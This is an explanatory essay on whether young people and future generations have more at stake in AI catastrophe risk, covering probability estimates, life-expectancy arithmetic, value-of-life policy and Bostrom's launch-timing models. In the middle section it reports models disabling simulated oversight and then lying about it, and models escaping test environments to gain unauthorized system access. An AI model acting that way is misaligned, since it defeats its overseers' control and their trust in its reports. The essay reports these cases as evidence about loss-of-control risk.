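# Age, descendants and the urgency of AI risk

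## What is the argument that the young have more at stake in AI risk?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills or permanently disempowers all or nearly all of humanity. Researchers, politicians and AI companies disagree about how likely such an event is and how much anyone should do about it. One argument in this debate is that people in their twenties have more of their lives left to lose than people in their eighties, and that if humanity died out, later generations would never exist. Some people conclude that politics should treat AI risk as urgent, whatever older voters and politicians feel about it.

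People tend to make this argument in one breath, but it has five separate steps, four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe within the next few decades.
2. In that catastrophe a young person would lose more years of life than an old one.
3. The catastrophe would also prevent all later generations.
4. Older people have little to lose, and so they are indifferent.
5. Politics should therefore treat AI risk as urgent despite them.

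These claims differ in kind. The claim that AI may cause a catastrophe is a forecast. The claim that the young would lose more years is close to arithmetic, though it leaves open how much each year should count. If everyone dies, it is true by definition that no later generations would follow, but this is much less clear if humanity only loses power, since disempowered people may go on having children. Whether older people are indifferent is a factual question that pollsters can check. Only the last claim in the argument is about what anyone should do.

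The conclusion also does not depend on every premise. If older people turn out to care a great deal about AI risk, the words "despite them" no longer apply, and the case for urgency is easier to make because there is nobody to overrule.

The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion. A huge possible loss makes a problem important, but other problems competing for the same attention may be more pressing. In 2023 a group of AI technologists signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A reply on the website fast.ai, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), granted that AI progress might be raising the chance of extinction but rejected the ranking because other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. By contrast, a respondent to a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, an American research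 centre, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction ought to be "an overriding priority". Both could accept every step of the argument before the last.

### Three groups of people

The argument does not distinguish between older people now alive, younger people now alive, and people not yet conceived. A phrase like "our children's future" can refer to both young people and people not yet conceived. A girl who is ten in 2026 is already alive and has most of her life to lose, while her granddaughter has not been conceived and may never exist, depending on what happens in the meantime. "Future generations" here means people like the granddaughter, not very young people.

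Two imaginary disasters show the difference between harm to the young and harm to future generations. In the first, a disease kills half of everyone under thirty and then disappears. The young suffer terrible losses, but humanity recovers and later generations are born. In the second, a pollutant makes every human being infertile and does no other harm. Everyone alive has a normal lifespan, whatever their age, though the last of them would have a hard old age with nobody to run the hospitals. Nearly all the lost life is that of people who are never born. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would do both kinds of damage, so it is easy to mistake the premise about lost years for the premise about lost generations.

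Older people have fewer years left to lose, but they can still have a stake in their descendants' survival. *The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), models the risk that one person dies separately from the risk that humanity ends. In the model, people can hedge against their own deaths, partly or fully depending on the set-up, by having children. Children are no hedge against extinction, because they die too. So an eighty-year-old who cares about her grandchildren has more at stake than her own remaining years. The model also finds that people who acknowledge the risk of extinction become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to pay for preventing it. That result is awkward for campaigners, and it presumably applies to the young as much as to the old.

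Young people can also have more at stake in AI without any catastrophe. In *AI is eating young people* (2026), the Intergenerational Foundation, a British think tank, focuses on jobs and power. It argues that AI makes managers with decades of experience more productive, while the skills of the young go out of date faster and they have the least money to fall back on. This argument concerns only people alive today, not those yet to be conceived. The evidence for it is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, cites several studies in which employment fell for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations. It also cites research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment.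 Both findings could be right, since total employment can stay flat while the age mix of workers shifts.

### Two views of what makes an outcome worse

Ethicists have long disagreed about how much people who have not yet been conceived matter. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist regardless of the choice. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, and never regret it, their decision is worse for nobody, because the child never exists. On this view, the decision therefore made nothing worse.

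On the impersonal view, additional good lives make an outcome better, whoever lives them. For example, two worlds might be alike except that an island is empty in one, while in the other a thousand people live there happily and trouble no one. On this view, the world with the islanders is better, even though nobody in the emptier world is missing out on anything.

Human extinction comes out as terrible on both views, but the sums look different. On the person-affecting view one counts roughly eight billion deaths and asks how much each victim lost, and then ages matter a good deal. On the impersonal view one adds every good life that would have come later. If there would have been enough of those, the difference between a victim of twenty and a victim of eighty nearly vanishes from the total. The argument about the young therefore draws on two rival views at once. A person who gives lost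 generations their full impersonal weight hardly needs to mention anybody's age, and a person who counts only the living gets no help from the generations to come. (People can and do take positions in between.)

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

None of this matters much in practice if the forecast is wrong, and people disagree enormously about the forecast. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also includes replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills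 all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

Critics suspected the warning was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That is a decent answer for Coxon, but it does not cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there. The warning was not new either. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same thing to far smaller audiences.

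Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and to be made safe. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, was asked about Hubinger's figure on the BBC that same week.

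Hinton told *Newsnight* that 10% did not seem an outlandish estimate, and that nobody knows how to make a good one. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The timing matters for the argument about age because hardly anyone now over seventy would live to face a danger forty years away, while a great many would live to face one ten years away.

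Hinton usually gives a range of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the number is not based on science or research. In DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* of October 2026, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He wants people to understand that the danger is real, and said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang is right that Hinton used no method to reach the figure, but that does not mean the true risk is small, since a guess is as likely to be too low as too high.

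Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 1,321 people answered. Their median guess was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports those figures alongside the answers of an audience at Harvard, whose median on a slightly different version of the question was around 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the gap suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is asked.

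In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts about an event milder than extinction, a catastrophe directly due to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Extinction must be less likely than the catastrophe, since every extinction would also count as one.

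| Whose estimate | Event | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | No date | 99.99% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | No date | 10–25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Next few decades | 10–20% | DoNews |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% | Axios |
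| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they do not measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in such lists, many experts name no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction or only a permanent loss of power. Track records do not identify the better forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) did about equally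 well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would make escape possible. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But on long tasks, these systems lost track of their progress and failed. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task AI agents can handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have more than doubled again by December.

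*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, repeats that present capabilities are insufficient, but it cites the Safety Report for this, so it adds little independent support. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as PBS reported. Those incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but they make February's reassurance look dated. Even a review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), covers only models released up to mid-2025, and it says that it does not refute the theoretical arguments for the risk.

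Sceptics doubt the forecast for several reasons. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That prediction was wrong, which is a fair reason to distrust insiders' dates but a weaker reason to think runaway self-improvement will never happen.

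In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball is less concerned with the numbers than with who gets to define the debate. He argues that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and that journalists who assume the builders must know best have fallen for it. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in the news coverage. Ball's criticism is a good reason to ask for arguments instead of credentials, but it offers little help in judging the size of the risk. He also concedes that Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, is not simply a spokesman for the industry.

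The remaining premises don't require an agreed estimate of the risk. Someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% will disagree about how much to spend on it, but both still have to ask who would lose what. Only someone confident that the risk is almost zero can ignore that question, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence.

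## How much more would a young person lose than an old one?

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone tomorrow, each victim would lose the years they would otherwise have lived. Statisticians estimate the average number of those years for people of a given age, called remaining life expectancy. In the United States it is 59.7 years at age 20, 32.0 years at 50 and 9.4 years at 80, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026).

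Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. A person's expected loss is that chance multiplied by the chance they are still alive when the danger comes and by the years they would have left then. If the danger comes now, everybody is alive, so each person's expected loss is a tenth of their remaining life expectancy. That is about 6 years for the twenty-year-old, 3.2 years for the fifty-year-old and 11 months for the eighty-year-old.

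If the same danger were forty years away, the twenty-year-old's expected loss would fall to 2.1 years, because they have about a 90% chance of reaching 60, when Americans have 23.6 years left on average. The fifty-year-old has only a 28% chance of reaching 90 and would have less than five years left by then, so their expected loss would fall to about six and a half weeks. The eighty-year-old would have to reach 120 to lose any years to it, and the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which starts with 100,000 births of each sex, has nobody left by the age of 113.

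The figures from Arias and colleagues give these expected losses, in years, for a 10% chance of catastrophe at four dates:

| Age today | Danger now | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |

The later the danger comes, the higher the ratio of the youngest person's loss to the oldest's, rising from about 6 to 1 now to 25 to 1 in ten years and roughly 500 to 1 in twenty. But the difference in years lost shrinks, from 5.0 now to 2.1 in forty years, because today's young people will have aged by then.

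The claim that older people have little to lose is much more accurate for a distant danger than for a near one. For a seventy-year-old, a 10% risk in thirty years means an expected loss of about two days of life, while the same risk in ten years means more than eight months. Hinton's change in his estimate from 30 years or more to perhaps ten therefore means that older people have more to lose.

The life table behind these figures holds death rates constant at their 2024 level, but medical progress would probably add more years to young lives than to old ones. Averages also hide large differences between people of the same age. An American Indian or Alaska Native man of 20 has 49.3 years left on average, while an Asian American woman of 35 has 53.4. Weighting people by their remaining years would therefore mean ranking them by sex and race as well as by age, which hardly anybody would accept.

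Most of the people at risk are fairly young. *Population Age Structures of Countries* (Chamie, 2026) puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion and its median age at about 31, so roughly half the victims of a catastrophe today would be younger than that. Only about one in ten would be 65 or over, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses 40 years as a round figure for the average time people have left. At that average, the people alive today have about 330 billion years left in total, and a 10% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of 33 billion years.

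The youngest populations are mostly in Africa. The median age is 16 or lower in Chad, Mali, Niger and Somalia, while it is 42 or higher in about 50 countries and territories, many of them in Europe and East Asia. Bostrom thinks people in the young countries have somewhat fewer years at stake on average, even though they are younger, because people in rich countries live long enough to make up for being older.

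### Are years the right measure?

The usual reason for counting years comes from Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970). Nagel was answering Epicurus's puzzle about how death can be bad for the dead if they no longer exist and feel nothing. He replied that something can be bad for people without being unpleasant to experience, and that death is bad because it deprives them of the good things they would have had if they had lived longer. Philosophers call this the deprivation account.

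Nagel compared Keats, who died at 25, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Both will be dead for ever, but Keats missed decades that Tolstoy had, so in that sense Keats lost more. Nagel added that this does not make Tolstoy's loss small.

On the deprivation account, the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. A 20-year-old patient with a month to live loses a month. If AI would otherwise have given everyone a much longer life, as Bostrom assumes it might in his timing models, an 80-year-old could lose far more than 9.4 years.

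Taken literally, the account also implies that the worst time to die is at birth, when an American has 79 years left. Many people think it is worse to die at 20. Jeff McMahan tried to explain why in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), using what he called time-relative interests. How much reason someone has now to care about a future year depends on how good that year will be and on how closely their present mind is connected to their mind in that year, through memories, plans, desires and character. A newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of this week, so it has only a weak present interest in the life of the adult it may become. A twenty-year-old may have plans that stretch decades ahead. On McMahan's view, the loss from dying rises through childhood, peaks somewhere in youth and then declines.

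The twenty-year-old still loses more than the eighty-year-old on this view, but the gap probably narrows. Most people of 20 have only a loose connection to the pensioner they may become, so their most distant years count for less. McMahan's account does not specify how fast the connection fades. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the twenty-year-old's 59.7 years are equivalent to 27.6, the fifty-year-old's 32.0 to 20.4, and the eighty-year-old's 9.4 to 8.1. The twenty-year-old then loses 3.4 times as much as the eighty-year-old, rather than 6.4 times, and only about a third more than the fifty-year-old.

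Other people hold that each death counts equally, however many years the person loses. They argue that everyone who dies loses everything they have, and that a murderer does not deserve a lighter sentence because the victim was old. That is a good point about murder, but it concerns the respect that killers owe their victims, and two victims can deserve equal respect while losing very different amounts. The equal view also implies that a drug postponing death by a day is as valuable as one postponing it by sixty years, which is hard to believe.

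Even if every death counts equally, regardless of the years lost, the young have more at stake in a distant catastrophe because they are more likely to be alive when it happens. A 10% risk today gives everybody a 10% chance of being killed. If the same risk comes in forty years, the chance of being killed is 9% for someone who is twenty today, less than 3% for someone who is fifty, and practically zero for someone who is eighty.

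### Fair innings and the full cup

The philosopher John Harris discussed another way to think about age, the "fair innings" argument, in *The Value of Life* (1985). An innings is a batsman's turn in cricket, and the argument is that everyone should get a decent turn at life, perhaps seventy years, and that anything after that is a bonus. On this view, dying when you want to go on living is a misfortune even at 80, but at 20 it is also a tragedy. So when there is not enough treatment for everyone, people who have not had their innings should come first. The health economist Alan Williams developed the idea in 1997 as a way to weight the benefits of health care.

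Under a simple cut-off at 70, a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old have equal claims because neither has lived a full life, and an 80-year-old comes after both. Counting the years left would put the 20-year-old well ahead of the 50-year-old.

Bostrom compares four ways of taking lifespan into account when judging who is worse off to begin with. This matters because many ethicists think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. It can reverse the argument about the young. A person with only a few years left has less to lose, but may count as worse off for that very reason and so deserve more weight.

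To test the options, Bostrom imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let the recipient live to 50.

| What counts | Who is worse off | Who has the stronger claim to the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | The old | The twenty-year-old |
| Years already had | The young | The ten-year-old |
| Total years | People whose whole lives will be shorter | Neither |
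| Full cup | People who may die before about seventy | Neither |

Bostrom finds it implausible that the ten-year-old should take priority merely for having lived less. He thinks the two claims are equal or, if not, that the twenty-year-old's is stronger. The example seems to be a reason not to count the years a person has already lived, since each patient would gain the same twenty years at the same age. But neither patient is near seventy, so we can't conclude from this example whether people who have had a long life should have lower priority than people who have not.

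Bostrom argues that in rich countries people of about 80 will have the shortest lives overall, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. If so, counting total years would favour the old. But at the death rates in the 2024 life table, Americans now aged 20 would live to 79.7 on average, and those who have already reached 80 would live to 89.4. Medicine would have to add about ten years to the lives of today's 20-year-olds for them to live as long as today's 80-year-olds. This may well happen, especially with help from AI, but Bostrom's conclusion depends on it.

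The "full cup" is the idea that dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little, like pouring water into a cup that is already full. It resembles the fair innings argument, but that argument is about fairness between people. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would lengthen to match, whereas seventy years would still be roughly enough on the full cup view, because it is about what extra years are worth to the person who lives them.

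Bostrom rejects the full cup idea for two reasons. First, he suspects that people confuse old age with what tends to come with it today, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the sense of being a burden. If medicine could give people of 80 their health back, and their friends were still around, it is hard to see why another year should be worth less to them just because they had already lived eighty. Second, old people themselves often disagree with it. In a 1998 study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. The surviving patients were willing to give up even less when researchers asked them again a year later.

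The hospital study is more relevant to an AI catastrophe than the point about restored health. Unless AI or some other technology would have made the old young again, a catastrophe would deprive today's eighty-year-olds of an ordinary old age, with its ailments. The patients in the study were living through that kind of old age, in hospital, and most wanted to keep nearly all of it. Their answers are strong evidence against treating nine years of it as nearly worthless, though they do not show that nine years are worth as much as sixty.

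### How governments have dealt with age

Governments have had to put figures on these questions. To decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death. It is about $10 million in the United States. The economists Aldy and Viscusi, in *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, give a simple example. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to reduce their risk of dying by one in ten thousand, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death, and nobody knows in advance whose. (The economist Charles Jones starts from the same kind of figure to work out how much to spend on AI risk.)

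Some governments have placed a lower value on the lives of older people. In 2000 Canada used a value 25% lower for people over 65, and a year later the European Commission recommended that member countries use a value that declines with age. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used $2.3 million for people over 70 and $3.7 million for younger people in an analysis of Clear Skies, a plan to reduce air pollution. It also did the analysis using $6.1 million for everybody, as an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, pointed out.

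Older Americans were furious about what critics called the "senior death discount". At a 2003 hearing in Los Angeles, protesters wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. John Graham, the White House's head of regulation, replied that recent rules valued each year of life at $273,000 for seniors and $172,000 for people under 65. Both sides had a point, because a higher value per year can still give a lower value per life when fewer years are left. At those rates, an eighty-year-old's remaining 9.4 years are worth about $2.6 million, and a fifty-year-old's remaining 32 years about $5.5 million.

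Protests met EPA officials at every stop of what they had billed as a listening tour (Herz-Roiphe, *Is the Price Right?*, 2010). At the last stop, on 7 May 2003, the agency's head, Christie Whitman, gave in: "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making" (quoted in Reason, *Cost of Living*, 2003). Later that month Graham told other agencies that recent data did not support the practice. The discount had come from a 1982 British survey, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*.

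Aldy and Viscusi suspect that few people would have objected if the EPA had instead put a premium on children's lives. A premium for the young can produce the same ranking as a discount for the old, so the objection is partly to the presentation. Campaigners on AI risk would presumably be better received if they talked about how much the young could lose rather than how little the old could.

The discount also reduced the estimated benefits of cutting air pollution by far more than it would reduce those of preventing an AI catastrophe. Of the 7,900 deaths a year that the EPA expected Clear Skies to prevent, 6,000 were among people aged 65 or over, and the discount cut the plan's estimated benefits by 28%. An AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages, and only about a tenth of the world's population is over 65. Taking 37% off the value of these older people's lives would reduce the total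 value of the lives lost by about 4%.

Governments could also look at how people value their own lives at different ages. Aldy and Viscusi estimated this in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, using the extra pay American workers get for jobs with a higher risk of death. In 2000, the implied value of a life was $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24. It rose to $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44 and fell to $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62.

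But workers of different ages also belong to different generations. People born later tend to earn more over their lives, and richer people will pay more for safety, so a comparison made in a single year makes older workers seem to value their lives less than they really do. Aldy and Viscusi combined eight years of data to separate this cohort effect, which is due to when people were born, from the effect of age. After the correction, the value workers placed on their lives rose from $3.4 million at 18 to a peak of $7.8 million at 46, then fell only to $5.1 million at 62, compared with $1.7 million at 62 without the correction.

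A worker of 62 puts a higher price on safety than a worker of 18, who has far more years ahead. This is probably because young workers earn little and cannot easily borrow against their future earnings, so they have less to spend on safety. The difference does not show that an 18-year-old has less to live for. Willingness to pay is useful for setting budgets, but it is a poor guide to who would lose most.

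The results also suggest that the value of a year of life changes with age. When Aldy and Viscusi spread the value of a life over the years a worker had left, the value of a year peaked at $401,000 at the age of 54. It was still about $350,000 at 62, higher than for any worker under 40. Until their mid-fifties, people seem to value each year more as they have fewer left, and after that the value falls slightly. Aldy and Viscusi had no workers over 62 in their data, so their results don't show how much an eighty-year-old would value her last nine years. They also measured the extra pay individual workers receive for taking small risks themselves, which doesn't show what anyone would give to stop their children and grandchildren dying too.

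## Do older people stand to gain from faster AI?

The calculations so far cover only AI's possible harms, while Bostrom's February 2026 paper also includes its possible benefits. Superintelligence that went well might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and old people have the least time to wait for that. An eighty-year-old could therefore have a selfish reason to want AI sooner, even at some risk, while a twenty-year-old has a selfish reason to wait for safer AI.

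Some critics of AI development compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a heart patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. He thinks humanity is in the patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day. The patient may still want to wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom works out how long a wait would be worth it, counting only people alive today. (He leaves later generations for future work.)

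### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1 / 0.0007). If it goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

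Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides. But the risk limit depends heavily on that figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If life after success were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom doesn't work out limits for different ages, but they can be calculated from his formula and the American life table. The table below rounds the years left at 20, 50 and 80 to 60, 32 and 9. The last column applies a discount rate, which gives benefits less weight for each year they are delayed. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3%, an extra-long life of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6 undiscounted years, not much more than the 27.6 that a twenty-year-old's remaining 60 years are worth.

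| Age | Highest risk worth taking if success gives 1,400 years | If success adds 20 years | If success gives 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 25% | 15% |
| 50 | 98% | 38% | 37% |
| 80 | 99% | 69% | 75% |

If people stand to gain 1,400 years of life and don't discount them, they should accept almost any risk, whatever their age. If the gain is smaller, or people discount it, older people should accept more risk than younger people. At a 3% discount rate, Hinton's usual risk estimate of 10% to 20% is about the highest a twenty-year-old should accept, but far below the limit for an eighty-year-old. This difference comes entirely from the extra years. If superintelligence made everyone's life twice as good without making it longer, the limit would be 50% at every age.

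### When to launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Safety researchers could use a delay to reduce the risk, though people would go on dying of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which gives the average of 40 years, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

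(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this level is about 19%. People should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. Suppose that AI launched today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If that risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If it falls by 5% a year, the best wait is nearly nine years. If it halves every year, the best wait is less than four years, because most of the danger has gone by then. The best time to launch can still be dangerous. In the 5% case, the chance that everyone dies is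 still 32% after the wait.

In this model, discounting usually makes people more willing to wait for the launch, because it reduces the value of distant centuries far more than the value of the next few years, so people have less reason to rush towards those centuries. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can make people want it sooner, because they place more weight on enjoying the improvement soon.

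Bostrom also accounts for people valuing each extra year less when they already have many. Few people, for example, would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Using a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, he treats 1,400 years of life as about 14 times as valuable as 40 years, although 1,400 years is 35 times as long.

The next table applies his formulas to a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

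| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk is 20% now | Best delay if it is 50% now |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | About 1 year | 8.4 years |

Even if the future were infinitely good, launching AI immediately would be justified only if the risk were at most 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year. Above 34%, people gain more from better odds than they lose by waiting.

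In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from the time between being able to build it and releasing it widely. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can test superintelligence itself, he expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years just before release. In some, it is also worth hurrying through the first phase, a combination he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

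He also tries a version with safety tests during the pause. Nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five on average. The tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help if whoever is in charge acts on the results, launching sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures.

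### How long each age group should wait

Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier AI launch than the young and healthy, but he doesn't calculate how much earlier. As a rough rule, someone who cares only about their own survival gains from waiting another year as long as the delay improves their chance of surviving the launch by more than their chance of dying during that year.

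Suppose the risk of dying in the launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After a year it is 18%, so the chance of surviving the launch has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. A 20-year-old American has about a 0.1% chance of dying within a year, so waiting improves their overall chance of survival. For an 80-year-old American, the chance of dying within a year is about 5%, which outweighs the gain. If they wait, they have a 95% chance of being alive for the launch and then an 82% chance of surviving it, or 78% overall, compared with 80% if the launch happens today.

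Applying the rule year after year, with death rates rising as people age, gives these approximate waits:

| Age today | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 50 | 2 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 80 | None | None | 3 years |

The conflict between age groups is real, but it depends on how quickly safety improves. At a 20% risk, an eighty-year-old gains from a year's delay only if the risk falls by more than about a fifth during that year. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first months after researchers have the finished system to test. If he is right, people of all ages have more reason to support a short pause at that point than any other delay.

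Old people also have a strong selfish interest in safety work that causes no delay. Reducing the risk from 20% to 10% would raise an eighty-year-old's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 90%. Launching two years earlier would help them slightly less.

The same reasoning applies to humanity as a whole if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces one person's chance of dying. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), humanity should wait to deploy AGI until the yearly improvement in safety is no greater than that background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year or less, humanity should be at least as patient as a twenty-year-old. Binder was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that bigger gambles are rational for selfish people, so spreading safety techniques may not always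 make extinction less likely. Presumably a selfish developer with a safer system would launch it earlier.

The rule leaves out discounting, the value of the ordinary years before the launch, and everything people want besides their own survival, including their grandchildren's safety. It also assumes that success would save an eighty-year-old as surely as a twenty-year-old, but new treatments take years to test and distribute, and about a quarter of Americans aged 80 die within five years. Nobody knows how quickly the risk would fall during a delay, or whether it would fall at all if less careful developers used the time to catch up.

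### A bargain over the date

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives the example of a 55-year-old choosing between advanced AI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, and advanced AI in 70 years, with a 1% risk. Choosing AI today might make selfish sense, because the 55-year-old will almost certainly be dead in 70 years, but it would be abhorrent to anyone who cares about all later generations.

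But most younger people would be in the same position. A twenty-year-old has only about a 27% chance of living to 90, so tossing the coin would be better for them too. At American death rates, only children under about twelve have a better than even chance of being alive in 70 years. With a delay that long, nearly everyone alive has the same selfish interest, which conflicts with the interests of people not yet conceived. The interests of the young and the old conflict when the delay is a few years or decades.

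About two years before Bostrom's paper, an anonymous poster on an online forum described what this might do to politics. The writer wanted superintelligence to arrive as late as possible while still saving them and the people close to them. They suspected that others secretly felt the same, but found it almost taboo to say so. If people said it openly, they would have to negotiate a date, which would determine who could live indefinitely and "who gets left behind". The writer saw no fair way to compensate the people left behind and expected bitter conflict.

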